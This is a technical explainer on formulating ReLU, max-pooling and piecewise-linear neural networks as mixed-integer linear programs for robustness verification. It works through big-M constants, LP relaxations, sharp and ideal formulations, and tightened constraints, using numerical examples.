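# Encoding max-pooling, residual layers and classification properties in mixed-integer programs

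## How a neural network becomes a mixed-integer program

Neural network verification, a branch of formal verification, proves statements about every output a trained network can produce, whereas testing only samples some of them. One family of methods encodes the network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which is a set of linear constraints, and usually a linear objective, over variables, some of which must be integers. If the network has only linear and piecewise-linear parts, this encoding is exact, so anything a general-purpose solver proves about the program also holds for the network, apart from floating-point rounding errors.

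### Asking for a counterexample

Verifying a network $f$ means determining whether its output $f(x)$ satisfies a property $P$ for every input $x$ in a bounded region $C$. In the most studied case, $f$ classifies images, $C$ contains every image whose pixels are each within $\epsilon$ of the corresponding pixel in a given image, and $P$ holds when the predicted class is the same as for the given image.

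$C$ contains infinitely many inputs, so checking them in turn is hopeless. But $P$ holds everywhere in $C$ exactly when these conditions have no common solution:

$$x \in C, \qquad y = f(x), \qquad P(y) \text{ is false}.$$

To verify a property of a network, we can search for an input that violates it. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, calls this the counterexample query. Optimization solvers handle this kind of problem, in which one point must meet a list of conditions. Anyone can run a solution through the network to see the property fail, and a proof that no solution exists proves the property. Given enough time, a MILP solver always finds a solution or proves that none exists.

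Gradient-based attacks also look for counterexamples, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compared such an attack with a MILP solver on classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. For one convolutional network, with pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a strong gradient attack found misclassified variants of 4.11% of the test images. The solver found them for 4.38% and certified all the other images. For a network of the same design, trained and tested with changes of up to 0.4, the attack found them for 39.22% and the solver for 48.98%, so the attack missed misclassified variants of nearly 10% of the test images.

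### Piecewise-linear networks

A function is piecewise linear if its domain can be cut into finitely many polyhedra (regions with flat faces) and the function is linear, up to an added constant, on each of them. Fully connected, convolutional and average-pooling layers are linear in this sense on their whole domain. Units such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes $\max(x, 0)$, have more than one linear piece. Chaining piecewise-linear functions gives another piecewise-linear function. Sigmoid and tanh units are curved, so they are not piecewise linear. Neither is the softmax that turns a classifier's raw scores, called logits, into probabilities, but Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023) note in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* that a verifier can leave it out and compare the logits.

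Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Fixing that choice for all $N$ ReLUs in a network reduces the network to a linear map plus a constant. The difficulty is that there are up to $2^N$ combinations of these choices. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, point out that a problem linear programming could solve without the ReLUs becomes NP-hard with them. A MILP represents the choices with binary variables, which must be 0 or 1.

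### The ReLU in four inequalities

Let $y = \max(x, 0)$, and suppose we already have proven bounds $l \le x \le u$ with $l < 0 < u$. The standard encoding adds one binary variable $\delta$ and four inequalities:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le u\,\delta, \qquad y \le x - l(1-\delta).$$

When $\delta = 1$, the last inequality becomes $y \le x$. Together with $y \ge x$, this forces $y = x$, and $y \ge 0$ then makes $x$ nonnegative. The remaining constraint, $y \le u$, holds because $x$ never exceeds $u$. When $\delta = 0$, the inequality $y \le u\delta$ becomes $y \le 0$. Since $y \ge 0$, this forces $y = 0$, and $y \ge x$ then makes $x$ zero or negative. The last inequality becomes $0 \le x - l$, which every $x$ in the range satisfies. Conversely, every $x$ between $l$ and $u$ is feasible for at least one value of $\delta$, so the encoding excludes none of the unit's real behaviour.

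Inequalities like the last two go by the name of big-M constraints: the binary variable switches each of them off by adding a constant (traditionally $M$) large enough to make it harmless. With $l = -2$ and $u = 3$ they read $y \le 3\delta$ and $y \le x + 2(1-\delta)$, and three sample inputs give:

| $x$ | with $\delta = 0$ | with $\delta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | $y = 0$ | impossible: $y \le -1$ and $y \ge 0$ |
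| $0$ | $y = 0$ | $y = 0$ |
| $2$ | impossible: $y \le 0$ and $y \ge 2$ | $y = 2$ |

At $x = 0$ both settings work, which does no damage since they agree on $y$.

If $l \ge 0$, the unit always passes its input on and the encoding shrinks to $y = x$. If $u \le 0$, it shrinks to $y = 0$. Such a unit is stable, and it needs no binary variable. Stability matters a great deal in practice. In one MNIST network of 48,064 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues found that on average only 312 could switch between their two pieces when the input pixels moved by at most 0.1, and verification took 46 seconds per image. Another network had just 500 ReLUs, but 298 of them could switch, and it took 312 seconds. (Stability is not the whole explanation. For the large network the bounds also ruled out about seven of the nine wrong classes in advance, and for the small one none.)

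### Relaxations, sharp and ideal

Solvers start from the LP relaxation, the linear program that remains when each $\delta$ may take any value from 0 to 1, rather than trying all settings of the binary variables. Linear programs are comparatively quick to solve, and if the relaxation has no solution, neither does the MILP. However, the relaxation also contains points the network can never produce. In the example above, when $x = 0$ and $\delta = 0.4$, both upper limits on $y$ are 1.2, so the relaxation allows $y$ to be as large as 1.2 although the true output is 0.

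To see everything the relaxation allows, eliminate $\delta$. From $y \le u\delta$ we get $\delta \ge y/u$. The other upper limit is $y \le x - l + l\delta$, and since $l$ is negative its right-hand side is largest when $\delta$ is smallest. Substituting $\delta = y/u$ gives

$$y \le \frac{u}{u-l}(x-l),$$

which for $l = -2$, $u = 3$ is $y \le \tfrac{3}{5}(x+2)$. Together with $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge x$ this cuts out the triangle with corners $(-2,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(3,3)$. No convex region containing the graph of the function on this interval could be smaller, so the triangle is the graph's convex hull.

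*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) defines three terms for how good a formulation of a neural network is. A formulation is valid if it contains exactly the function's input-output pairs when the binary variables are restricted to 0 and 1. It is sharp if its LP relaxation, projected onto the input and output variables, is the convex hull of the function's graph. It is ideal if every binary variable is 0 or 1 at every corner point of the LP relaxation.

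The big-M encoding of a ReLU with a single input is ideal, and one can check this by hand. A corner in the three variables $(x, y, \delta)$ is a point where three of the four inequalities hold with equality. For $l = -2$ and $u = 3$, the four possible choices of three inequalities give the corners $(-2,0,0)$, $(0,0,0)$, $(0,0,1)$ and $(3,3,1)$, and $\delta$ is 0 or 1 at each of them.

Every ideal formulation is sharp, but the converse is false. Vielma (2015) gives a counterexample in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming Formulation Techniques*, using a function with three linear pieces. Minimizing over the relaxation of a textbook encoding can return the correct minimum, 1, and an input that attains it, 2.5, but set two of the binary variables to one half. The solver then has to do more work even though it has already found the correct minimum and input.

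That extra work is branch and bound. The solver first solves the LP relaxation of the whole problem. If the relaxation is infeasible, no counterexample exists. If its solution has 0 or 1 for every binary variable, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise the solver picks a binary variable with a fractional value, creates two subproblems with that variable fixed at 0 and at 1, and treats each in the same way. When the task is to minimize a quantity, such as the lead of the correct class over a wrong one, each relaxation also gives a lower bound on the minimum in its subproblem, and the solver discards any subproblem whose bound is no better than a solution it has already found. In the worst case the tree of subproblems grows to all $2^N$ combinations. A tight relaxation keeps the tree small because the solver can stop splitting subproblems earlier.

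### Joining the parts

The mixed-integer program for a whole network combines the encodings of its parts, using the output variables of each layer as the input variables of the next. Constraints for the input region and the negated property complete the program. If each part's encoding is valid, the whole encoding is too.

Bunel and colleagues use a small network that shows the whole procedure. It has two inputs, each between $-2$ and $2$, and computes

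$$s = x_1 + x_2, \qquad p = \max(s,0), \qquad q = \max(-s,0), \qquad y = -p-q.$$

The property to prove is $y > -5$, so the program contains its negation, $y \le -5$. Since $s$ lies between $-4$ and $4$, the upper limits on the ReLUs are $p \le 4\delta_p$, $p \le s + 4(1-\delta_p)$, $q \le 4\delta_q$ and $q \le -s + 4(1-\delta_q)$. Adding these four inequalities cancels the binary variables and $s$, leaving $2p + 2q \le 8$. Hence $y \ge -4$, which contradicts $y \le -5$, so the property holds. This argument doesn't require $\delta_p$ and $\delta_q$ to be whole numbers, so the LP relaxation is already infeasible and no branching is needed. Gokavarapu proposes that solvers export the multipliers of such sums as exact fractions, so that a separate checker can confirm an infeasibility proof without trusting the solver.

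Joining ideal encodings of individual ReLUs does not always give an ideal, or even a sharp, encoding of the network. For example, if the same two ReLUs form a network with input $s$ and output $p - q$, the output always equals $s$, so the convex hull of the network's graph is a line segment. At $s = 0$, however, the joined relaxation allows $p = 2$ with $q = 0$, so the output can be 2 where it should be 0. This happens because the relaxation treats the units separately and can combine values of $p$ and $q$ that no input produces together. Branching on $\delta_p$ immediately fixes this case, since both settings force $p = 0$ at $s = 0$.

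The big-M encoding can also be loose for a single ReLU. A ReLU in a network receives a weighted sum of many inputs, and the encoding bounds that sum but does not link the binary variable to the individual inputs. Anderson and colleagues give the example of the ReLU of $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$, with both inputs between 0 and 1. At $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ the true output is 0, and the convex hull allows only 0 because this input is a corner of the square. The big-M relaxation also allows 0.25. The error can grow without bound as the number of inputs increases. For a plain sum of $n$ inputs, with $n$ even and each input between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, they give a point where the error is $\gamma n/2$.

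### Four measures of cost

An encoding of any network part can therefore be judged by four quantities: the number of binary variables, the number of continuous variables, the number of constraints, and the tightness of the LP relaxation. Improving one often worsens another. Huchette and colleagues compare the big-M encoding with an "extended" one, which gives each ReLU separate copies of its inputs for the active and the inactive case. Both use one binary variable per unit. For a network of $L$ layers with at most $n$ units each, the number of constraints grows like $Ln$ under big-M, while the extended encoding needs on the order of $Ln^2$ continuous variables and constraints. The extended encoding is ideal for each unit, weighted sum included, but it has often run slower than that would suggest, so tightness alone is a poor predictor of solving time. Vielma warns more generally that the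 inner workings of modern solvers make it hard to predict which formulation will perform best, even though tight relaxations and good performance tend to go together.

### Where the approach came from

Several MILP verifiers for ReLU networks appeared in 2017. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, computed how large a perturbation a classifier tolerates. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, checked a controller with three hidden layers of 16 units that balances a pole on a cart. They used a single "sufficiently large" constant $M$ for every unit. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, gave another model, with separate lower and upper bounds.

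Replacing the bounds with a single large constant keeps the encoding valid but makes the relaxation much looser. If $-10$ and $10$ replace $-2$ and $3$ in the earlier example, the relaxed output at $x = 0$ can reach 5 instead of 1.2. Tjeng and colleagues tested a much milder version of this, replacing $l$ and $u$ with $-M$ and $M$, where $M$ is the larger of $-l$ and $u$. The mean time per image on one MNIST network rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600 seconds, most of it spent preparing bounds. With all their improvements, they handled a residual network of 107,496 units and reached their time limit on only 0.31% of the images.

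That figure seems inconsistent with a recent survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026), which puts the practical limit of MILP formulations at a few thousand ReLUs. The most likely explanation is that the large network had been trained for robustness, which tends to make units stable, leaving few able to switch. A network without that training can be far harder to verify, even at a fraction of the size. The leading verifiers have since moved from general MILP solvers to faster, specialised ways of bounding the outputs, but they still rely on branch and bound.

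Networks also contain operations other than ReLUs. Max-pooling outputs the largest of several values and needs its own binary variables. Leaky ReLU replaces the flat piece of the ReLU with a gently sloping one. Tjeng and colleagues note that batch normalization and the shortcut connections of residual networks are linear after training, so neither needs a binary variable. The property being verified must also be encoded. "The class never changes" fails if any wrong class scores higher than the correct one, and this "or" is not a linear constraint.

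## Max-pooling with one binary variable per input

A max-pooling layer shrinks a grid of numbers, usually the output of a convolutional layer, by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. Each patch, called a window, is typically a 2×2 square. The stride is the distance the window moves from one position to the next. With a 2×2 window and a stride of 2, the windows tile the grid without overlapping, so a 24×24 grid becomes a 12×12 one. The layer has no weights, so we need only the bounds on its inputs to encode it.

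Within one window, a max-pooling layer computes $y = \max(x_1, \dots, x_k)$. This function has $k$ linear pieces, one for each input that might be the largest, and the usual encoding gives each piece its own binary variable.

### The encoding and its proof

Suppose we have proven bounds $l_i \le x_i \le u_i$ for each input. The encoding is

$$y \ge x_i, \qquad y \le x_i + M_i(1-a_i) \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, k,$$

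$$a_1 + \dots + a_k = 1, \qquad a_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Setting $a_i = 1$ selects input $i$ as the maximum, and $M_i$ is a big-M constant still to be chosen. A window with $k$ inputs needs $k$ binary variables, one continuous variable, $2k$ inequalities and one equation. Because the binary variables sum to 1, they have only $k$ possible settings rather than $2^k$.

The first of two steps in proving the encoding valid is to show that every solution has the right $y$, whatever the values of the constants. Since the binary variables sum to 1, exactly one of them, say $a_j$, equals 1. The upper limit for input $j$ then becomes $y \le x_j$, which together with $y \ge x_j$ forces $y = x_j$. The other lower limits make $y$ at least as large as every other input, so $y$ is the maximum. Setting $a_j = 1$ for an input below the maximum gives no solution, because $y$ would have to be at most that input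 and at least the maximum.

The second is that the constraints admit every combination of inputs within the bounds, which does depend on the constants. Take any such combination, let $x_j$ be its largest value, and set $a_j = 1$, the other binary variables to 0, and $y = x_j$. All the lower limits hold, and so does the upper limit for $j$. For every other input $i$ we need $x_j \le x_i + M_i$, so $M_i$ must be at least the largest amount by which the maximum can exceed $x_i$. If a constant is too small, the program excludes some valid inputs, and the solver may then report a false property as proved.

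If two inputs tie for the largest value, we can mark either one as the maximum. The program then has two solutions for the same network input, but both give the correct $y$.

### How large the constants must be

The lead of $x_j$ over $x_i$ is at most $u_j - l_i$. Bunel and colleagues cover every possible winner at once by using the largest upper bound in the window:

$$M_i = \max_j u_j - l_i.$$

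Tjeng and colleagues notice that the constraint for input $i$ has to be harmless only when some other input wins. They leave $u_i$ out of the maximum:

$$M_i = \max_{j \ne i} u_j - l_i.$$

If we know only the inputs' bounds, no constant smaller than $M_i$ is valid. When $x_i$ equals its lower bound and the other input with the highest upper bound equals that upper bound, the difference between them is exactly $M_i$.

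The two choices differ only in the constant for the input with the highest upper bound, and only by the gap between that bound and the second-highest. The ReLU shows that this difference can loosen the relaxation. A ReLU is a window with two inputs, $x$ and the constant 0, and the second choice of constants reproduces its standard encoding exactly. The first choice raises the constant for $x$ from $-l$ to $u - l$. In the earlier example, with $l = -2$ and $u = 3$, the constant grows from 2 to 5, and the relaxed output at $x = 0$ rises from 1.2 to 1.875.

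*Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* (Aftabi, Moradi and Mahroo, 2024) still uses the larger constants in its formulation of max-pooling.

### Inputs that can never win

Often the bounds already show that some inputs cannot be the largest. Let $x_m$ be an input with the highest lower bound in the window, $l_m$. Any other input $i$ with $u_i \le l_m$ can go, because

$$x_i \le u_i \le l_m \le x_m,$$

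so removing $x_i$ leaves the maximum unchanged. Its binary variable and both its inequalities disappear too. If only $x_m$ survives, the encoding shrinks to $y = x_m$ and needs no binary variable at all, just as for a stable ReLU.

The word "other" is necessary. Suppose $x_1$ is fixed at 2 and $x_2$ lies between 0 and 2. The highest lower bound is 2, and both inputs have upper bounds of at most 2, so without "other" the rule would remove both. Tjeng and colleagues state the rule with "at most", but their pseudocode removes an input only if its upper bound is strictly below the highest lower bound. That version can never remove $x_m$, though it keeps an input that could at best tie with $x_m$.

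Their procedure also reduces the work of computing bounds. It starts with interval arithmetic, which gives loose bounds quickly by adding up worst cases layer by layer. It then solves linear programs, which is slower, to tighten the bounds only for inputs that could still be the maximum. The same test, applied to logits rather than a pooling window, ruled out most of the wrong classes in advance in their large MNIST network.

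Comparing bounds can miss an input that is never the maximum. Let $s$ lie between 0 and 4, with $x_1 = s$ and $x_2 = s - 1$. The second input is always smaller, but its upper bound of 3 is above the first input's lower bound of 0, so the rule keeps it. Anderson and colleagues describe an exact test, which solves one linear program for each input. For input $i$, the program maximizes a number $\Delta$ subject to $\Delta \le x_i - x_j$ for every other input $j$, with the inputs written as functions of the previous layer. If the optimum is not positive, input $i$ is never strictly larger than all the others and can be removed. For the second input in the example, $\Delta$ is at most $-1$. The encoding is still valid if such an input is kept, so a modeller can skip the test where the linear programs would take more time than they save.

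### A window with numbers

Consider a 2×2 window with these bounds:

| Input | Lower bound | Upper bound | $M_i$, largest upper bound in window | $M_i$, largest upper bound among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| $x_3$ | −2 | 0.5 | dropped | dropped |
| $x_4$ | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The highest lower bound is 2, from $x_4$. Since $x_3$ never exceeds 0.5, it drops out. The other two have upper bounds above 2 and stay. With the smaller constants, the encoding is

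$$y \ge x_1, \quad y \ge x_2, \quad y \ge x_4, \quad a_1 + a_2 + a_4 = 1,$$

$$y \le x_1 + 5(1-a_1), \quad y \le x_2 + 4(1-a_2), \quad y \le x_4 + 2(1-a_4).$$

At $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 2$, $x_4 = 3.5$, the true maximum is 3.5. Marking $x_4$ as the maximum gives $3.5 \le y \le 3.5$, and the other two upper limits, 7 and 6, do not restrict $y$ further. Marking $x_1$ or $x_2$ would require $y \le 2$ and $y \ge 3.5$, which is impossible.

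The LP relaxation is less exact. To find the largest $y$ it allows at this point, turn each upper limit on $y$ into a limit on a binary variable:

$$a_1 \le 1 - \frac{y-2}{5}, \qquad a_2 \le 1 - \frac{y-2}{4}, \qquad a_4 \le 1 - \frac{y-3.5}{2}.$$

The three variables must sum to 1, so the three right-hand sides must sum to at least 1. This simplifies to $0.95y \le 4.65$, or $y \le 4.89$ after rounding. The relaxation reaches that value with $a_1 \approx 0.42$, $a_2 \approx 0.28$ and $a_4 \approx 0.30$. Each input is in effect partly selected as the maximum, which loosens all three upper limits.

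Both refinements lower the relaxation's upper limit on $y$. With a constant of 3 instead of 2 for $x_4$, the relaxation allows $y$ up to 5.19, which is more than the window can ever output. Adding the constraint $y \le 5$ would reduce this limit to 5. Keeping $x_3$ in the window, with a value of 0 and a constant of 7, raises the limit from 4.89 to 5.17. So dropping an input that can't be the maximum also tightens the relaxation for the remaining inputs.

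Part of the gap between 3.5 and 4.89 would remain in any convex relaxation. The point lies halfway between $(4, 1, 2)$, where the maximum is 4, and $(0, 3, 5)$, where it is 5. Any convex region that contains the function's graph must therefore allow 4.5 there, and the convex hull allows nothing larger. Since the encoding allows 4.89, it is not sharp, and hence not ideal. Stronger constraints can remove the excess of 0.39.

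Branching removes the rest, but the two branches are not equally effective. Fixing $a_4 = 1$ sets the window's output to $y = x_4$. Fixing $a_4 = 0$ only rules out one candidate for the maximum, and the relaxation still allows $y = 4.22$ at the same point, even though neither remaining candidate can be the maximum there. The solver has to branch again, on $a_1$, to rule out both remaining cases.

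### Merging the ReLU with the pooling

In many convolutional networks, pooling comes after a convolution and a ReLU. Let $f_1, \dots, f_k$ be the convolution's outputs in one window, each an affine function (linear plus a constant) of the previous layer's outputs. The ReLUs replace each $f_i$ with $\max(0, f_i)$, and the pooling takes the largest result:

$$y = \max\bigl(\max(0, f_1), \dots, \max(0, f_k)\bigr) = \max(0, f_1, \dots, f_k).$$

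The two sides are equal because the largest of several maxima is the largest of all the numbers inside them, and 0 needs to appear only once. The three layers therefore reduce to one maximum of $k + 1$ affine functions, one of which is always zero. Anderson and colleagues' theory covers maxima of any number of affine functions, including the ReLU and max-pooling as special cases, so it also applies to the merged window.

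For a 2×2 window in which nothing is stable, merging changes the size of the encoding as follows. The $f_i$ are expressions in earlier variables, so they do not count as variables themselves.

| | ReLUs and pooling encoded separately | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Binary variables | 8 | 5 |
| Continuous variables | 5 | 1 |
| Inequalities | 24 | 10 |
| Equations | 1 | 1 |
| Settings of the binary variables | 64 | 5 |

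Pooling first and then applying a single ReLU gives the same output, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. This encoding also takes five binary variables.

The rule for dropping inputs carries over if we treat 0 as an input whose bounds are both 0. Any $f_i$ with $u_i \le 0$ drops out, since it cannot exceed 0. If some $f_i$ has $l_i \ge 0$, then 0 drops out. For instance, suppose the four inputs of the example window are convolution outputs, before any ReLU. Then 0 drops out because $x_4$ is at least 2, $x_3$ drops out as before, and three binary variables remain. Encoding the ReLUs separately would require a fourth binary variable for $x_3$, because its ReLU is unstable, even though its output never reaches the next layer.

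The merged encoding uses fewer variables, but its relaxation can be either tighter or looser than that of the separate encodings. If a window has four convolution outputs, each with bounds $-2$ and $2$, and all of them equal $-2$, the true output is 0, but the separate encodings allow $y$ up to 1.5 and the merged one up to 1.33. If it has two outputs, $f_1$ in $[-4, 1]$ and $f_2$ in $[-1, 4]$, both at their lower bounds, the true output is again 0, but the separate encodings allow $y$ up to 0.8 and the merged one up to 1. Experiments are therefore needed to determine which version solves faster, although the reduction from 64 settings to 5 is a good reason to try merging first.

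Merging also requires that nothing else in the network uses the individual ReLU outputs. If a shortcut connection carries them past the pooling layer, the program still has to contain them.

### Overlapping windows and average pooling

When the stride is smaller than the window, neighbouring windows share inputs. The encoding still works, but a shared input needs a separate binary variable for each window that contains it, because it may be the maximum in only some of them.

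Merging also saves less when windows overlap. Suppose a layer has $n$ ReLUs and $W$ windows of $k$ inputs each. Separate encodings use $n + kW$ binary variables and the merged encoding uses $(k+1)W$, so merging saves $n - W$. For 2×2 windows that tile the grid, $n = 4W$, and merging saves three of the eight binary variables per window. With 3×3 windows and a stride of 2, there are still about four ReLUs per window, so merging again saves about three variables per window, but out of 13. With a stride of 1, there are almost as many windows as ReLUs, and merging saves almost nothing.

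Average pooling is linear, so the single equation $y = \frac{1}{k}(x_1 + \dots + x_k)$ encodes a window exactly, with no binary variables. Choosing max-pooling instead adds a combinatorial choice to the verification problem at every window.

### What MILP verifiers have done with pooling

Cheng and colleagues had already encoded max-pooling in 2017 by splitting a window of four inputs into two pairs, taking the maximum of each pair, and then taking the maximum of the two results. Each of these three maxima used three binary variables, so a window needed nine, compared with four when each input has one. They described their benchmark networks by the number of neurons in the hidden layers and reported no result for a pooling layer.

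Fischetti and Jo's model in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* already had one binary variable per input. They wrote the upper limits as indicator constraints (if $a_i = 1$, then $y \le x_i$) instead of choosing constants. Indicator constraints are a solver feature that enforces an inequality only when a binary variable has a given value. The solver either converts them to big-M constraints or handles them while branching. Fischetti and Jo warned that such constraints tend to produce very hard problems, and their results support this even without pooling. Their largest test network had only 70 ReLUs in its hidden layers. When they searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, the solver finished 7% of the runs within five minutes, and 67% after they had tightened the bounds.

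Tjeng and colleagues proved their encoding correct, but the two convolutional networks they describe in their experiments have no pooling layers. The smaller one shrinks its grids by moving the convolution filter two pixels at a time, which is a linear operation. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) lists max-pooling among the layers that one MILP verifier supports, but support for a layer does not imply that anyone has measured how much computation it adds.

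*Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence about how max-pooling affects running time. Its verifier searches for attacks that work against several classifiers at once. It encodes max-pooling layers with big-M constraints and passes the program to the commercial solver Gurobi. Gross, Jansen and colleagues report that convolutional and max-pooling layers largely determine the running time, and they attribute this to the greater number of matrix operations. For pooling, the extra binary variables seem at least as likely a cause. The experiments do not separate the effects of the two kinds of layer, and the images were tiny, at most 10×10 pixels in the results they highlight.

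The encoding is well established, but its effect on running time in large networks with pooling is mostly untested in this work. Anyone choosing among the MILP tools of 2025 and 2026 should check whether each one supports pooling, and ask for running times on a network that contains a pooling layer.

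## Tighter formulations of the maximum

At the sample point in the example window, where $x_1 = x_2 = 2$ and $x_4 = 3.5$, the standard encoding lets $y$ rise to 4.89 while the convex hull stops at 4.5. A classical construction closes this gap at the price of many extra variables. Anderson and colleagues found a way to close it without them. Their method covers the maximum of any $d$ affine functions,

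$$y = \max\{f_1(x), \dots, f_d(x)\}, \qquad f_j(x) = w_j \cdot x + c_j,$$

over a box $D$ in which each of $n$ inputs has bounds $l_i \le x_i \le u_i$. A plain pooling window is the case $f_j(x) = x_j$, with as many pieces as inputs. A ReLU has two pieces, its weighted sum and 0.

### One polyhedron for each winner

Let $D_j$ be the part of the box where $f_j$ is at least as large as every other piece. Over $D_j$ the graph of the maximum is a polyhedron,

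$$P_j = \{(x, y) : x \in D,\ y = f_j(x),\ f_j(x) \ge f_i(x) \text{ for all } i\},$$

and the whole graph is the union of $P_1, \dots, P_d$. So a pair $(x,y)$ is correct if it lies in $P_1$ or $P_2$ or any of the others. Such an "or" of conditions is a disjunction, and optimization over unions of polyhedra goes by the name of disjunctive programming.

Its standard tool is the extended formulation of Egon Balas, already met in its version for the ReLU, with one copy of the inputs for each alternative. For a pooling window with $k$ inputs, write $x^{(j)}$ for the copy that belongs to winner $j$. The constraints, for all $i$ and $j$, are

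$$x = \sum_j x^{(j)}, \qquad y = \sum_j x^{(j)}_j, \qquad \sum_j a_j = 1, \qquad a_j \in \{0,1\},$$

$$l_i a_j \le x^{(j)}_i \le u_i a_j, \qquad x^{(j)}_j \ge x^{(j)}_i.$$

If $a_j = 1$, the bounds force every other copy to zero, so $x = x^{(j)}$. The last inequality then makes input $j$ the largest, and $y = x_j$.

The formulation is also ideal. Dividing each copy in a point of the LP relaxation by its $a_j$ gives an input whose maximum is at $j$ (copies with $a_j = 0$ are zero and drop out). The point is therefore an average of mixed-integer solutions, weighted by the $a_j$. A corner of a polyhedron is never an average of other points in it, so at a corner a single $a_j$ equals 1. In the example window, the relaxation reaches its largest $y$ at the sample point with $a_1 = a_4 = \tfrac12$. The copies are half of $(4,1,2)$ and half of $(0,3,5)$, which sum to $(2, 2, 3.5)$, and $y = 2 + 2.5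 = 4.5$.

The extended formulation is much larger than the standard encoding. A 2×2 window needs 16 copied variables and 44 inequalities, compared with 8 inequalities in the standard encoding. A 3×3 window needs 81 copies and 234 inequalities, compared with 18. Vielma (2015), in *Embedding Formulations and Complexity for Unions of Polyhedra*, notes that no known general formulation is small, ideal and free of copies. According to Anderson and colleagues, extended formulations probably run slower than their tightness suggests because their block structure makes the linear programs degenerate. Many constraints then meet at the same corner, and the simplex method can take steps that don't improve the objective.

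### The Cayley embedding

We can eliminate the copies by finding the inequalities that the extended formulation implies for $x$, $y$ and the binary variables alone. These inequalities describe the Cayley embedding, which is the convex hull of the polyhedra $P_j$ after we attach to each one a label, the vector with a 1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. Every corner of the hull is a corner of some labelled $P_j$, so its label consists of zeros and ones and the formulation is ideal.

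For example, the single-input ReLU with bounds $-2$ and $3$ has two pieces, so one binary variable can label them. The flat piece runs from $(-2,0)$ to $(0,0)$ with label 0, and the sloping piece runs from $(0,0)$ to $(3,3)$ with label 1. The convex hull of the labelled pieces is a tetrahedron with the same four corners found earlier for the big-M encoding of this unit.

Unfortunately a solver needs the inequalities that bound the hull, and knowing the corners doesn't readily give them. Anderson and colleagues start from the largest $y$ that the hull allows for given $x$ and $a$:

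$$\max \Big\{ \sum_j a_j f_j(p_j) \ :\ \sum_j a_j p_j = x,\ \ p_j \in D_j \Big\}.$$

In words, we write $x$ as a weighted average of points $p_j$, one from each winning region, and average the outputs with the same weights. The constraint $p_j \in D_j$ is awkward because the winning regions can have complicated shapes, and even checking one candidate inequality requires solving a linear program over each of them.

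### Letting every piece use the whole box

The remedy is to relax $p_j \in D_j$ to $p_j \in D$, so that each $p_j$ can lie anywhere in the box, and to add the lower bounds $y \ge f_j(x)$ for every $j$.

The formulation stays valid because, when $a_j = 1$, the relaxed upper limit is $y \le f_j(x)$, and the lower limits then force $f_j(x)$ to be the maximum. It is also sharp. If an average used piece $j$ at a point where piece $i$ is larger, moving that share of the weight from $j$ to $i$ would raise $y$. So when the solver can choose the weights freely, the highest $y$ comes from an average that uses each piece only where it is largest, even though no constraint requires this.

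Linear programming duality turns the relaxed upper limit into inequalities, one for every vector $\alpha$ of $n$ numbers:

$$y \le \alpha \cdot x + \sum_j a_j \max_{p \in D} \big( f_j(p) - \alpha \cdot p \big).$$

Each inequality is valid because, when $a_j = 1$, the maximum over $p$ is at least its value at $p = x$, so the right-hand side is at least $f_j(x)$.

On a box, only finitely many of the infinitely many vectors $\alpha$ are needed. The inner maximum splits into one term per input, so the right-hand side is piecewise linear in each $\alpha_i$, with kinks only where $\alpha_i$ equals some piece's weight on input $i$. The minimum lies at a kink, so it is enough to choose one piece for each input $i$ and set $\alpha_i$ to that piece's weight on the input.

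### Tightened big-M constraints

The simplest choice takes all the weights from the same piece $\ell$. Since the $a_j$ sum to 1, the inequality then becomes

$$y \le f_\ell(x) + \sum_{j \ne \ell} N_{\ell j}\, a_j, \qquad N_{\ell j} = \max_{p \in D} \big( f_j(p) - f_\ell(p) \big).$$

This gives $d$ upper limits, as many as in the standard encoding, and adds no variables. The limit for piece $\ell$ now has a separate constant for each possible winner $j$, equal to the largest lead that piece $j$ can have over piece $\ell$, instead of one constant large enough for any winner.

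In a plain pooling window $N_{\ell j} = u_j - l_\ell$. The example window has these constants:

| Upper limit from | if $x_1$ wins | if $x_2$ wins | if $x_4$ wins | standard constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | – | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| $x_2$ | 3 | – | 4 | 4 |
| $x_4$ | 2 | 1 | – | 2 |

At the sample point the three upper limits are

$$y \le 2 + 3a_2 + 5a_4, \qquad y \le 2 + 3a_1 + 4a_4, \qquad y \le 3.5 + 2a_1 + a_2.$$

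Adding the three inequalities with weights 7, 1 and 18 gives every binary variable the coefficient 39. Since the binary variables sum to 1, the result is $26y \le 79 + 39$, or $y \le 4.54$. The relaxation attains this bound at $a_1 \approx 0.38$, $a_2 \approx 0.27$ and $a_4 \approx 0.35$. Better constants alone therefore remove about nine tenths of the excess over the convex hull.

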